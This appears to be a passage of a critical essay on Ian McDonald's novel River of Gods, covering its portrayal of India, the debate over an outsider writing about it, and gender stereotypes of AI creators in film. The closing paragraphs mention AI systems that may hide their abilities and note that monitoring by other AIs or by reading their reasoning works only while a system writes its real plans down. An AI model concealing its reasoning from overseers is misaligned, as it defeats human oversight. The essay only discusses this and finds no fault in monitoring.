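In the novel, American combat robots enforce the law and collect debts in the streets of Varanasi. They pick up some local habits, such as wearing bindis, but the locals don't seem to do much to them. The reviewer expected students and petty criminals to take the robots apart and reprogram them for fun, and wanted to see one with its serial number filed off, washing dishes at the back of a restaurant. Instead, a single mobster runs an underground aeai industry.

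This is a good criticism, though the novel does contain Indian technology. Ray Power, an Indian company, builds the collider, and *Town and Country* is Bharat's great export. But the aeais probably pay for the collider and certainly run *Town and Country*, so Indian engineers get little credit for either.

In the companion stories, McDonald comes closer to what couchtomoon wanted. Ashok, in *The Little Goddess*, breeds aeais. Dan Hartland, reviewing *Cyberabad Days* for Strange Horizons, describes the teenagers in "Sanjeev and Robotwallah", who have anime-inspired names and fashions and command battalions of war robots from a warehouse with a Coke machine. But they drive the robots rather than rebuild them, and neither story is part of the novel.

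The scene about the singularity shows the difficulty with Lull, because it has an American professor teaching an Indian girl. When Aj asks him a question, he answers, "Okay mystery girl, what do you understand by singularity?" McDonald undercuts this to some extent by giving Aj a direct connection to the aeais, while Lull has only theories about them, but Lull still gives the lecture that Aj might have given better.

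Lull could have been an Indian professor who worked with Durnau in the United States, fought the Hamilton Acts there and then went home to hide, and the plot would hardly have changed. McDonald may have made him American because he wanted a foreigner for a science fiction *Kim*. Kipling's hero, the orphaned son of an Irish soldier, wanders through India with a lama who is searching for a sacred river, while British intelligence uses him. Lull likewise wanders through India, with a girl who is searching for her parents, while American intelligence looks for him. If McDonald intended the parallel, he also took over an awkward feature of *Kim*.

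A smaller problem is that the person who goes into space in *River of Gods* is Durnau, who comes from the University of Kansas. In Business Standard, the Indian critic Nilanjana S. Roy calls McDonald's future India "riveting and eerily plausible". She also observes that Africans, Latin Americans and South-East Asians rarely explore space in science fiction.

The most developed defence of McDonald is an academic one, Banerjee's (2016) *Crossing the Border*. *Crossing the Border* argues that McDonald's Indian fiction departs from the Orientalism of most Western science fiction, which treats Asia as an exotic and backward contrast to the West. Banerjee draws on theories of cross-cultural representation by Shameem Black and Peter Heehs. He concedes that McDonald's empathetic approach has flaws, but considers it very appropriate for fiction that crosses borders in an age of globalization.

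Banerjee also says that an author needs to understand a culture deeply, but he warns that relying too heavily on "native informants", members of the culture whom outsiders ask to speak for it, can create false expectations. This seems right, since no single reader from Varanasi or Bangalore could vouch for a novel about a whole subcontinent. Praise from Indian readers therefore cannot settle the matter in McDonald's favour.

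McDonald told SFFWorld that the general opinion among Indians was "not bad for a firangi", or foreigner. He had also seen a long online argument, among people who he said had not read the book, about what right a Westerner had to write about India. He replied that he was the one living in "the British Empire's last colony", meaning Northern Ireland.

That is a weak answer. Living in Belfast might give a writer some sympathy with colonised people, but it wouldn't teach him anything about Varanasi, and his critics were asking who gets to describe India to the rest of the world. He makes a better case later in the interview, when he says growing up in Northern Ireland taught him to notice the small signs by which people work out each other's religion, which could be a matter of life and death there. This is useful training for a novelist whose cast includes the only Muslim in a Hindu government.

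McDonald took the argument seriously and concluded that he should set more of his fiction in the developing world, because "the future comes to Kenya or Kolkata as surely as it comes to Kansas". This is generous, but it rather confirms couchtomoon's complaint, since the future still comes to Kolkata from somewhere else. He also said he didn't want to discourage Indian science fiction writers, and he urged an audience in Bangalore to support them, according to the Bangalore Literature Festival.

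Hartland calls McDonald's novels "about, but not of, India", and contrasts them with the fiction of Vandana Singh, who grew up in New Delhi. He thinks *Cyberabad Days* escapes the charge of appropriation because McDonald knows he is an outsider. In one story, an American consultant's son realises that nothing around him connects to his own life, and enjoys it anyway. Lull could have had a similar moment, since he has spent his exile in a village full of backpackers. But awareness is only a partial defence, because a writer can presume knowingly.

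### Gender and the lone genius

Cave, Dihal and colleagues (*Who Makes AI?*, 2023) studied how films portray the people who build AI. They started with 1,413 high-grossing or prize-winning films and identified 142 featuring AI, released between 1920 and 2020. They found 116 AI researchers in 86 of these films, and nine of the researchers (8 per cent) were female. Women make up about 22 per cent of the real AI workforce.

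The count is a little odd, because the 116 include corporations, robots and animals, and two of the nine female figures are an alien and an emoji. Counting only human beings makes almost no difference to the result. There were 88 men and seven women, so about 7 per cent were women. The team also classed 38 of the researchers as geniuses, 37 of them male. *Who makes AI?*, the journal version, discusses the lack of female directors as one explanation. No woman was the sole director of any of the 142 films.

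The study covers only films, so it cannot show whether McDonald did better or worse than other novelists. Half of his AI researchers are women, but with only two researchers the share had to be none, half or all. It is more useful to compare how the films treat the women they include.

Cave and colleagues found that about half of the women were subordinate to a man. Their fullest example is *Transcendence* (2014), whose married scientists, Will and Evelyn Caster, both have doctorates. At a public lecture, Evelyn comes on stage only to introduce Will. A fan asks "Dr Caster" for an autograph and means him, though she is standing beside him. Her role and skills are hard to make out, yet she later has to take apart an AI system he built and repurpose it. She finally sacrifices herself to shut down the AI he has become.

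The portrait of Durnau has some of the same problems. Lull was her mentor, and she is sent to fetch him because of the sphere. Reviewers disagree about her field. In a list of characters, Monsen introduces her as Lull's former lover before mentioning her work for the US government, though that order was Monsen's choice, not McDonald's.

On the whole, though, Durnau fares better than Evelyn Caster. She keeps watching Alterre after Lull abandons it, notices that something is wrong, and sees the sphere before he knows it exists. For most of the story she works while he hides, and McDonald gives her chapters of her own.

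Lull fits the pattern more closely. He is male, eminent and solitary, and he made a world full of living things, which is the kind of ambition the study found in many male creators. In the films, however, such men often build a machine to replace someone they have lost or to serve as an ideal lover, and nothing suggests that Alterre serves either purpose. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of scientists in science fiction films, describes the older stereotype of a man who works "alone and in isolated laboratories" on secret and dangerous research. Lull is isolated, but he has no laboratory, and his secret is that he has stopped doing research.

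McDonald's plot also gives a lone genius little chance of succeeding. However clever Lull is, he can't see the sphere until Durnau comes for him, and neither of them learns as much about the aeais' wishes as Najia does.

### Compared with AI research in 2026

The reviews are too old to compare the pair with the AI researchers of 2026, who have far more help. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how much of the work its coding agents can do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reported that in October the agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Their success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, which is similar to Durnau's job of watching Alterre. OpenAI wrote in September that people still judge which results to pursue, so Durnau would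 at least choose what to do next.

Lull would make an unusual outside expert. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks evaluators for expertise and independence, and gives a team from METR, a nonprofit, access like that of employees. Lull is fully independent, but he has had no access to anything for four years. Access also has limits, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment.

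The novel's treatment of minds that may hide their abilities has aged better. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Developers typically use one AI to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, and Mr Nandha also uses aeais to catch aeais. The Hamilton Acts require only a count of how many people a system has fooled. Reading the system's plans should reveal more, but this works only while the system writes its real plans down.
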